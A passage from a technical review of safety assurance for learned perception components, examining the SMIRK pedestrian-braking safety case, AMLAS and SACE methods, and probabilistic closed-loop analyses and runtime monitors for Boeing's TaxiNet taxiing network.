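Werling and colleagues found little help with this in the standards. ISO 21448 suggests that developers of highly automated cars break down an acceptable risk for the vehicle into performance figures for components, but they consider it vague on how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done this breakdown and assigned a target to the AI component.

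By contrast, a numerical example in ISO 21448 goes straight from the operational requirement to a test of the complete vehicle, without setting a target for any component. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the example, which concerns automatic emergency braking that triggers for no reason. The developer calculates the average distance between rear-end collisions for human drivers by dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions. Unintended braking must not happen more often than the collisions do. A statistical model then converts this criterion into a distance that the developer has to drive on real roads.

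For highly automated cars, the same calculation leads to test distances that nobody could drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, describes as appropriate a test distance similar to that for today's assistance systems, which have a human driver to fall back on. A developer who follows this advice needs other evidence for most of the safety claim. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work the supplier Continental funded, reviewed the known ways to reduce the test distance. They found that every one had gaps in its argument or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could replace road testing entirely.

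## A pedestrian emergency-braking system with a published safety case

ISCaP's published example covers a single hazard, but in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector, along with the code, requirements documents and 185 gigabytes of image data. They believe it was the first such case that outsiders could inspect in full.

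The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that Swedish companies and research institutes built in a two-year project. SMIRK assists a human driver on country roads. Its only action is to brake at full force when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They kept the ODD very small so that they could finish the safety case. The ODD is a single-lane asphalt road between open fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car drives at up to 70 km/h.

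### The AMLAS method

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages:

| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
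| 2. Requirements | Allocated safety requirements | Requirements that a learned model can meet and engineers can test, such as error rates; a review of them |
| 3. Data | Requirements on the model | Requirements on the data; separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Requirements on the model; development and internal test data | A trained model; internal test results |
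| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Results of independent tests |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; operating scenarios | Tests of the integrated system; a log of erroneous behaviour |

At the end of each stage, developers fill in a GSN template to produce that stage's part of the argument. The process involves 34 documents, data sets and other items. Developers can return to an earlier stage at any time, for example to collect more data after a failed test.

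The method has changed little since. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same six stages. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, rather than on generative models such as large language models.

AMLAS covers only the component. Developers must supply the system safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing this level on an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. The stage 1 template also includes an explicit assumption that the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct. Evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

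### SACE and the step between the methods

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is York's companion method for the whole system and has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control those scenarios. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design and look for hazardous failures in it. The seventh stage covers operation outside the intended context and would apply to the truck in the rain. The eighth is verification, where most of the changes in version 1.1 (July 2026) were made.

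SACE covers requirements down to the subsystem level and leaves those on individual components to other guidance, which for learned components is AMLAS. But AMLAS assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, so neither method covers the step from subsystem to component. SACE assumes that the developer already has a safety process in which the requirements at each level preserve the intent of those above, and that someone has defined "sufficiently safe".

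The University of York has an online guidance page on this step, *Validation of requirements on components*. The stated objective is to demonstrate that the safety requirements on each component are sufficient. In 2024, and still in November 2025, the practical guidance on how to do so read only "To be determined".

### From braking to detecting

SMIRK's only vehicle-level safety requirement is that it must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis workshop identified two ways SMIRK could violate this. It could miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, although the driver may still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

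The team turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an object that the car will reach in less than 4 seconds. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in that time. The "only if" became a requirement to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Borg and colleagues then set six performance requirements for objects within the 4 seconds:

- The detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
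- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least 10 images a second.

Four robustness requirements apply within 50 metres. The detector must perform as required in every situation in the ODD, and must identify pedestrians in any upright pose, whatever their size or appearance. None of these requirements has its own numerical limit.

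The safety case uses workshops and a formal inspection to support its claim that the detector's requirements are a valid development of the vehicle's requirement. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately, then compared their findings in a meeting. They noticed that the requirements on size and appearance were missing, and the team added them. But the reviewers could not check the 93% or the 7% against a crash rate, because the braking requirement does not include one.

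The way SMIRK uses its detector suggests a quite different balance between false detections and misses from the one in the published requirements. When the radar reports an object, SMIRK examines the latest camera image, and a single accepted detection is enough to start braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image, it can still detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs 21 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so SMIRK could miss a stationary pedestrian in 29 images in a row and still stop in time. But a single false detection can trigger full braking. The design therefore needs a very strict limit on false detections and a limit on long runs of misses, while scattered misses hardly matter.

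### Requirements on the data

Nobody programs a learned detector's behaviour directly, so engineers can't specify it in the usual way. Paterson and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the component's specification, so a requirement on the data is also a requirement on the component.

SMIRK has 20 requirements for its data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show the road from the car's camera position. They must include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away who are standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h. Each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

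Most of these come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a study by the car-parts maker Bosch and the University of York. Its version requires a "sufficient range" of pedestrians, distances and weather, which leaves a tester to decide what is sufficient. Borg and colleagues removed "sufficient" and required all types of pedestrian in the ODD, which was possible because the simulator's catalogue has only eight human figures.

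The team simulated 616 scenarios with each figure and 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones, which stand in for other objects on the road. They split the results as follows:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
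| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The training images use different pedestrian figures from the rest of the data because the images otherwise vary so little. As a result, the full dataset includes every type of pedestrian in the ODD, but the detector was trained on only three adult figures in ordinary clothes.

### The out-of-distribution check

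The detector may mistake an unfamiliar object for a person, so SMIRK has a separate runtime monitor that checks the detector during operation. The monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The developers trained it on the same kind of images as the detector. It reconstructs familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction indicates content unlike the training images. SMIRK applies the autoencoder to the part of the image where the detector has found a pedestrian. If the mean squared error between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake.

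The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between people and shapes. The final version was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, that object stays rejected, whatever later images show. This rule is meant to prevent ghost braking, but it also makes any wrong rejection of a pedestrian permanent.

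Leaving the brakes off when a detection is in doubt is tolerable in SMIRK only because a human is driving. In a driverless car with the same monitor, nobody would be there to stop for a pedestrian that the monitor had rejected.

### Results against each threshold

Engineers from a company that had not developed the detector tested it on the verification data. The table gives the results of this test and the earlier internal test, for the detector with and without the check.

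| Requirement | Limit | Internal, alone | Internal, with check | Verification, alone | Verification, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | **0.42%** | 0.012% | **0.21%** | 0.015% |
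| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | **2.3%** |

Figures in bold miss the limit. The system met the other two requirements. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, or about 19 images a second.

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections in both tests. The developers had chosen its confidence threshold to meet this limit on their own data, in which the only shape was a cylinder, and the detector then mistook other shapes for pedestrians. With the check, SMIRK rejected every shape, and the few remaining false detections were of pedestrians. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of the total area they cover. A loose box around a distant child therefore counts as false, even though braking for the child would be right.

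The rate of false detections also depends on the mix of images. About 97% of the images in both tests contain a pedestrian. In the internal test, the detector alone made false detections in about one in ten of the images without one. The published rate of 0.42% would have roughly doubled if the test set had included twice as many images of cones and spheres. Engineers would need to know how often such objects appear in front of a car to calculate a rate of ghost braking, and the safety case does not estimate this.

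The 2.3% in the last row is the more serious result. The requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to have more than one miss. Borg and colleagues tested against a limit of 3%, without giving a reason, and reported that SMIRK met all its requirements, but 2.3% exceeds the limit in the specification. On the verification data, the detector alone makes too many false detections, and with the check SMIRK misses pedestrians too often in succession.

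### The construction worker

The check made SMIRK miss pedestrians in only 21 more images from the internal test data, but in 2,762 more from the verification data. Of those 2,762 images, 2,546 showed the construction worker. SMIRK missed him in less than 0.1% of his images without the check and in 3.8% with it, about 30 times as often as it missed the woman in business clothes.

Almost all these misses occurred within 50 metres. Each of the three figures appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the construction worker about 9% of the time. This is above the 7% limit, and under the robustness requirements SMIRK must perform equally well regardless of a pedestrian's appearance. Borg and colleagues did not report this rate, but it can be calculated from their published counts. They examined children as the most troublesome group and found that SMIRK met the limits for them.

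The check worked as its developers intended. It detects inputs unlike the training data, which contained nobody in work clothes. But the vehicle's requirement is about whether the object is a pedestrian. When the team wrote the component's requirements, they replaced "not a pedestrian" with "does not resemble the training data", and this man fits the second description but not the first.

A table in the case links each requirement on the detector to the relevant data requirements. It lists the limit on repeated misses as unrelated to the data, but SMIRK violated this limit mainly because the development data left out some kinds of pedestrians.

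SMIRK also does badly with pedestrians partly outside the picture. With the check, it missed them in 22% of images. The team recorded this weakness in the erroneous behaviour log, which AMLAS requires for faults that the rest of the system may have to handle.

### Braking in the simulator

Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system. They divided starting positions, speeds, crossing angles and pedestrian figures into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of ranges. Another 13 scenarios had a shape in place of the pedestrian. They also ran all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

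SMIRK braked in every scenario with a pedestrian and never braked for a shape. Only four of the 25 original scenarios included the construction worker, too few to reveal the problem found in the image tests. Even if all 50 runs with pedestrians had been a random sample of the ODD, the 3/N rule would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in at most 6% of cases.

In two of the 25 original scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was driving at 16 m/s and hit her at 15.99 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision.

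The short distance does not fully explain the second collision. If the car had braked at only 4 m/s² from the start, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 11 m/s. Braking must have taken effect late. The detector apparently did not cause the delay, since it recognised her in the first image after the radar's report. The radar or the brakes may have caused it, but the published timings can't show whether either did, because they start only when the radar first reports an object less than 4 seconds away.

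### Where the thresholds came from

None of SMIRK's thresholds comes from a risk target. Borg and colleagues took the 93% threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They based the limits for misses and false detections on earlier research into monitors for neural networks. The 4-second threshold comes from the design of an earlier pedestrian detection system. The limit on repeated misses and the 50-centimetre threshold come from Gauerhof and colleagues.

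SMIRK's developers deliberately reused these numbers so that other researchers could compare results. They also checked some of the numbers. Braking-distance calculations confirmed that 4 seconds is enough, and tests showed that the detector could reach 93%. But these tests don't show how good the detector has to be. In ISCaP, a chain of probabilities gives the required performance for one hazard, and SMIRK's case has no equivalent.

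Gauerhof and colleagues studied a self-driving car that must stop if a pedestrian is using a crossing. They require the detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing when the car is 50 metres away, because they estimate that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. Their estimate assumes that the car drives at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h each second when it brakes comfortably on a damp road.

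The arithmetic behind the 50 metres doesn't quite work. The car takes three seconds to stop, but it would travel 50 metres in that time only if it didn't slow down. At the stated braking rate, it needs 25 metres to stop, which leaves 25 for reaction time. However, that rate is 5.6 m/s², nearly three times the 2 m/s² that Salay and colleagues used for a comfortable stop. At 2 m/s², the car would need 69 metres, and a detector that met the requirement would report the pedestrian too late. Because Gauerhof and colleagues published the derivation, readers can find and correct the weak premise.

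Gauerhof and colleagues write that the 50-centimetre limit rests on "an assessment" that this much error leaves a sufficient safety margin, but they give no derivation that anyone could check. The tolerable error would depend on how closely the car passes pedestrians, among other things. SMIRK's largest error was about a quarter of the limit, so the team never had to ask whether 50 centimetres was strict enough.

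The justification for the limit on repeated misses comes from a different system. Gauerhof and colleagues allow one miss in five images because the part of the car that receives the detections ignores changes in a single image. Their camera takes 30 images a second, so five images last a sixth of a second, in which the car travels 2.8 metres. SMIRK works at 10 images a second, so five images last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. SMIRK also reacts to single images, so the original reason for the limit doesn't apply to it.

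A risk target can also lead to requirements on how the car drives near pedestrians. *Automated Driving Safety*, a paper on minimum lateral distances to pedestrians, uses an acceptance criterion based on accident statistics to decide how a car should drive when pedestrians may be hidden beside the road. For SMIRK, a similar criterion could set the tolerable rates of missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and engineers could work out from these how strict the check should be. Without such a criterion, they have no common scale for comparing the wrongful rejection of a construction worker with an unnecessary stop for a cone.

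### What a simulator-only case can support

One part of the argument is unusually strong because the developers chose everything that can appear on the simulated road. They can list all of what Jackson calls environment assertions, and the simulator supplies the exact position of every pedestrian. Strange weather or bad labels therefore can't explain the conflict between the check and the limit on repeated misses. A developer can find such a conflict in simulation, before building a car, and change the data or the requirements.

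The measured rates apply only to this simulator. The verification data contain 208,884 images but only three human figures, so the detector may fail on others. The scenery hardly varies apart from moving clouds. The simulator gives all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, which may make them easier to tell apart than real people and objects. In earlier work, some of the team ran nearly identical scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

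Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, with the most change in the work on data and deployment. That is doubtful for the numerical limits, since the five-image rule already meant different things for two different cameras. The requirement to include all types of pedestrian would also need rewriting, because pedestrians on real roads are not limited to a catalogue of eight figures.

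## An aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera

SMIRK's developers measured its detector on single images and then ran the whole system in 76 simulated scenarios, but no calculation connects the two sets of results. Researchers have made such a calculation for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the offset) and its angle to the centreline in degrees (the heading). A controller uses these estimates to keep the aircraft near the centreline.

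Every error in this system affects the images that follow. If TaxiNet wrongly reports that the aircraft points left, the controller turns it right, and the next image is taken from a position where TaxiNet may be more or less reliable. An error rate on a fixed set of images therefore doesn't show how often the aircraft will leave the taxiway.

Boeing supplied two operational requirements. The aircraft must always stay within 8 metres of the centreline, to remain on the taxiway, and its heading must always stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction, because a larger angle would make it hard to steer back. Neither requirement specifies a maximum probability of violation.

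### The network as a random sensor

Corina Păsăreanu of NASA's Ames Research Center and colleagues published the calculation in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). Their model replaces the camera and the 24-layer network with a table of how often TaxiNet produces each output.

They started with 11,108 images from Boeing, labelled with the true offset and heading. TaxiNet's average error on these images was 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. They divided the taxiway into five positions, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three ranges of about 23 degrees each: left, straight and right. They then counted how often TaxiNet reported each range for each true range. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. For the heading, it gives these frequencies:

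| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet correctly identifies the heading of almost every aircraft that points left but only about half of those that point right. It also classifies nearly a third of those that point straight ahead as pointing left, and the controller then turns them right.

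The next step treats the table as a random sensor. At each time step, the model draws a report at random according to the measured frequencies, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves to a new position and heading. This makes the model a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of reaching a forbidden state instead of sampling random runs as a simulator would.

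A small invented example shows what the program does. Suppose an aircraft is either at the centre of the taxiway or at its edge. The controller drives straight on if the network outputs "centre" and turns if it outputs "edge". A turn takes the aircraft from the centre to the edge, or from the edge to the centre. Driving straight on keeps an aircraft at the centre but takes an aircraft at the edge off the taxiway. The network outputs "edge" for 10% of images from the centre and "centre" for 20% of images from the edge. An aircraft that starts at the centre therefore has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, of leaving the taxiway within two steps. Including longer paths, the probability of leaving within ten steps is 16%.

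Păsăreanu and colleagues asked PRISM for the probability that the aircraft ever breaks each requirement. In PRISM's notation, the query for the first one is

P=? [F (|offset| > 8 m)],

where F stands for "at some time in the future". If some risk remains wherever the aircraft is, this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so the answer is useful only for a stated number of steps.

The frequencies are estimates from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never reported a left-pointing aircraft as pointing right, so the model gives this error a probability of zero, but the table includes only 2,101 such images. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The team therefore also used a tool called FACT, which uses the counts behind the frequencies to compute a confidence interval for the final probability.

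### Checking each image first

The analysis also covers a version of the system with a runtime monitor that checks each image before the controller uses TaxiNet's output. The monitor applies rules about neuron activity in the network. The team had extracted these rules from cases where TaxiNet's output was wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one. After a set number of consecutive failures, it goes to a safe state, for example by stopping.

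Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Păsăreanu and colleagues built a new confusion matrix from only the images that passed and reran PRISM. They plotted the risk with and without the monitor as curves but gave no numerical values.

The monitor can make the aircraft stop quite often. If the system stopped the aircraft after three failed images in a row, and failures were independent, this would happen at about 0.6% of steps (0.179³) and in about one in five runs of 40 steps. If failures persist from one image to the next, as the LiDAR detector's misses can, the aircraft would stop more often.

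### Bright and dark taxiways

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and built a confusion matrix for each. TaxiNet identified the heading range correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet reported it as pointing left more often (621 images) than it gave the correct answer (499).

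The team then calculated the probability of breaking either requirement within 40 steps, given that the light could change after the first 20. "Pooled" means that the model used one matrix for all the images, as in the 2023 analysis.

| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Start: centred and straight | Start: close to centre | Start: far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
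| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

These are worst-case figures. The aircraft has to start as specified in only 90% of runs. The other 10% may start in the most dangerous state, so part of the 3.0% may come from those runs.

The separate figures show that TaxiNet does far better in bright light and that most of the risk comes from the dark. If the developer excludes darkness from the ODD, the risk falls by a factor of ten without any change to the network. An engineer who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that TaxiNet is not good enough in any light.

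Watson and colleagues proved a rule for cases where engineers don't know in advance how the light will change. If the probability of failure in each 20-step stretch is at most ε, and the aircraft ends each stretch within the limits the rule sets for starting one, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone they could use ε = 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% over ten stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark they needed ε = 0.306, which raises the upper bound to 67% after only three stretches. They warn against taking the absolute values too seriously, because the models are very abstract.

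### Working backwards to a requirement

So far the calculation has gone from the network's measured errors to the risk for the aircraft. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead started from the operational requirement and computed what the network has to do to meet it.

They split the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft, and M₂, the camera and the network. P is the operational requirement. They look for an assumption A about the network's reports that supports this argument:

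- if M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P;
- M₂ satisfies A;
- therefore the whole system satisfies P.

This is Jackson's E, S ⊢ R with A as the specification, except that a program finds A, a task Jackson left to an engineer. The program first checks that the aircraft stays safe if every report is correct, which reveals mistakes in the controller. It then considers every possible report in every state and marks those that lead to a violation. It also works backwards from states in which no report could prevent a violation. A allows every report left unmarked, so it is the weakest assumption, forbidding only reports that could cause a violation. The modelled system is safe if the network satisfies A and unsafe otherwise.

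In the two-state example, either report is safe when the aircraft is at the centre, but a report of "centre" when it is at the edge takes it off the taxiway. The component requirement is therefore that the network must report "edge" whenever the aircraft is at the edge. This requirement does not cover images from the centre, so a network that wrongly reported "edge" for half of them would still meet it, although the aircraft would swing from side to side.

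Requiring a learned network to make no errors is too strict, but the same model can be used to set a limit on the error rate. Suppose the aircraft may leave the taxiway in at most 1% of ten-step runs. If the network wrongly reports "edge" in 10% of images taken at the centre, it can miss the edge in at most about 1.2% of images taken at the edge. If the rate of wrong "edge" reports falls to 5%, the aircraft visits the edge about half as often, and the limit on missed edges rises to about 2.3%.

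For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a simpler model with three positions, each about 5.3 metres wide. One resulting requirement applies when the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right. TaxiNet must then report one of three states: right side and pointing right, right side and pointing straight, or centre and pointing right. Only the first is correct, but the controller turns left for all three, which is the only safe command.

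The published frequencies imply that TaxiNet gets both position and heading right in only 31% of such cases but gives one of the three acceptable reports in 74%, so a test for exact correctness would considerably overstate the danger. The remaining 26% of reports break the requirement, and in the model each of them immediately puts the aircraft off the taxiway or turns it too far.

Boeing has used requirements of this kind to help decide what its network must do. Anyone can trace a requirement here back through the controller's rules to the edge of the taxiway, whereas SMIRK's team had to take most of its thresholds from earlier publications.

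### A monitor that follows the reports

Nobody can prove that TaxiNet meets these requirements for every possible image, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also turned the assumption into a second kind of runtime monitor. This monitor checks the sequence of TaxiNet's reports. It can't compare a report with the aircraft's true position, because the system relies on TaxiNet to find that position.

In the two-state example, the aircraft starts at the centre, and the monitor has this information. After a first report of "edge", the controller turns and the aircraft moves to the edge, so the next report also has to be "edge". If the next report is "centre", the monitor stops the aircraft before the controller can act on that report.

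The monitor for TaxiNet has only seven states with three positions and 301 with 101 positions, and the larger monitor took 82 seconds to compute. PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks either requirement when it has the monitor. However, the probability that the monitor intervenes approaches 1 as the run gets longer, more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

The published code contains enough information to calculate how often the monitor stops the aircraft. With the frequencies above and the corresponding ones for position, the monitor does so within two steps in 8% of runs, within ten steps in 49% and within 20 steps in 75%. Without the monitor, the aircraft would break a requirement in the same runs. The monitor has the starting point and every command, so it can compute where the modelled aircraft is, and it rejects a report only when the resulting command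 would cause a violation. It therefore replaces every violation with a stop but does not reduce the number of errors TaxiNet makes.

The guarantee also depends on the aircraft moving exactly as in the model. On a wet taxiway or in a crosswind, a turn may not bring the aircraft back to the centre. The monitor would then use the wrong position and could accept a report that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. As with the truck's braking rate, the weak premise is about the environment, and testing the network more thoroughly would not reveal it.

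### A claim that changes while the aircraft taxis

An assurance case normally supports a decision made before the system enters service. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced the idea of updating it throughout the system's life, with an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Asaadi, Denney and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to autonomous systems with learned components and proposed a system architecture for it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from a German research project, describes Asaadi and colleagues' assurance cases as ones that can be executed and evaluated during operation.

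The group's example in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) is the taxiing aircraft, and the top claim is that its true offset from the centreline stays below 2 metres from the start of taxiing until it stops or takes off. This is much stricter than Boeing's limit of 8 metres. The reasoning is that an aircraft close to the centreline is less likely to run off the side. The 2-metre limit also requires much greater accuracy from TaxiNet, whose average error on Boeing's images was 1.2 metres.

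The later *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) derives requirements for the perception function, particularly its estimate of the offset, from system-level goals like this one. These goals must hold in rain, in crosswinds and at night as well as in good weather.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how the hazard arises when the aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind. A deviation has many possible causes, including centreline markings that aren't visible to the camera and a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the centreline. Either can lead to an excessive offset and then to the aircraft running off the side.

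A static case would contain one estimate of the risk for all these circumstances. A dynamic case attaches a probability to the claim and recalculates it from what the aircraft observes. Invented numbers show how this can work. Suppose that:

- the markings are hidden 1% of the time;
- the aircraft stays within 2 metres over the next stretch with a probability of 99.9% if the markings are visible and 90% if they are hidden;
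- TaxiNet's estimate jumps suddenly in 2% of images with visible markings and 60% of images with hidden ones.

Before any jump, the claim has a probability of 99.8%. After one jump, Bayes' rule raises the probability of hidden markings from 1% to 23%, and the claim's probability falls to 97.6%. After a second jump, it falls to 91%. If the developer has set a threshold of 98%, the aircraft slows down or stops after the first jump, even though its true offset may still be small.

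A developer can also collect such measurements over many runs. In a talk also called *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) described their work on safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and is attached to a claim. An indicator might count how often the offset exceeds 2 metres in a hundred runs. If the count crosses the threshold, engineers have to revisit the claim.

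The talk also includes an objection to frequent updates, which is that an argument that has to change after the system enters service was traditionally considered invalid from the start. This seems right when the reasoning changes, for example when engineers add a hazard that nobody had thought of. It doesn't apply to a new value for a quantity already in the argument, such as the probability that the markings are hidden. The updates on board the aircraft only change such values, so engineers still have to use the records to find causes that are missing from the model.

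Software on the ground can do some of the calculation for the aircraft. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the assurance case to the ground control system that operators already use to monitor remote vehicles.

### What the positions leave out

The PRISM models treat every place within a position as the same. In the five-position model, offsets of 1.7 and 4.7 metres belong to the same position, so the claim that the offset stays below 2 metres can't be stated in the model. The model also treats TaxiNet's errors as the same at both offsets. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the taxiway in this way can introduce inaccuracies.

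The choice of positions has a large effect on the result. The three-position model, with its published frequencies, gives a 94% chance of breaking a requirement within 40 steps. Watson and colleagues' five-position model gives 31% for the pooled images, even though it allows some bad starts. With three positions, one wrong turn takes a centred aircraft to the outermost position, still pointing outwards, and one more error can take it off the taxiway. With five, the aircraft can recover at a position in between. One model also treats errors in position and heading as independent while the other counts them together, so the number of positions may not explain the whole gap.

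A step also has no clear duration. An aircraft moving at 25 knots and pointing 23 degrees to one side needs about 0.6 seconds to move sideways by one position of 3.2 metres, so 40 steps would take about 25 seconds. The camera could take several pictures in each step, but the model allows only one report. Averaging several reports would lower the risk unless TaxiNet's errors persist from one picture to the next. If they do, the model overstates how easily the aircraft recovers, because it draws a new error at every step.

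Two later studies try to avoid relying on a single report per position. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a simulated taxiing task with 15 states. The network reports a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, so a controller can avoid commands that would be dangerous in any of them. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the table with a learned model that generates camera images for a given position. The paper compares generated images with real held-out ones for taxiing, but runs its full verification only on an emergency-braking task. This approach needs no confusion matrix, but its result depends on the quality of the generated images.

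### Other light, weather and airports

All these calculations assume that the images represent what the aircraft will meet. As the 2023 analysis states, the images must be independent samples from the operating conditions, and those conditions must not change. A confidence interval doesn't account for such a change, because it covers only the error from having a limited number of representative images.

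Tests in simulators show how easily the assumption fails. In one case from *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), the aircraft completes its task in the morning but runs off the runway at night from the same starting point. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (2020) reports that performance also depended on clouds and shadows. At 8 in the morning, TaxiNet did much worse under low cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 in the afternoon the reverse was true. When the team gave the controller the true position and heading instead of TaxiNet's estimates, all the failures disappeared, so the network had caused them all. The team then retrained the network.

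Cloud makes TaxiNet worse in the morning and better in the afternoon, which complicates splitting the images by condition. A single matrix for "cloudy" would combine the two effects, so engineers would need a separate matrix for each combination of cloud and time of day, and another set for each airport with different markings or paving. Each matrix needs enough images for all 15 combinations of position and heading, including positions near the taxiway's edge, which a well-steered aircraft rarely reaches.

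A developer could avoid some of this work by permitting the system to operate only in bright light. As with the truck on wet roads, some part of the aircraft would then have to detect whether the light is bright enough. By Watson and colleagues' figures, the risk over 40 steps rises from 3% to 32% if that part fails halfway through.

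## An underwater vehicle with reliability targets for its vision

TaxiNet's risk depended heavily on how much taxiing was done in the dark. An error rate in use always depends on the operational profile, because the profile determines how often difficult inputs occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built the profile into their estimate of a component's reliability. They also set out the earlier steps from a safety target for a vehicle to a target for its vision software.

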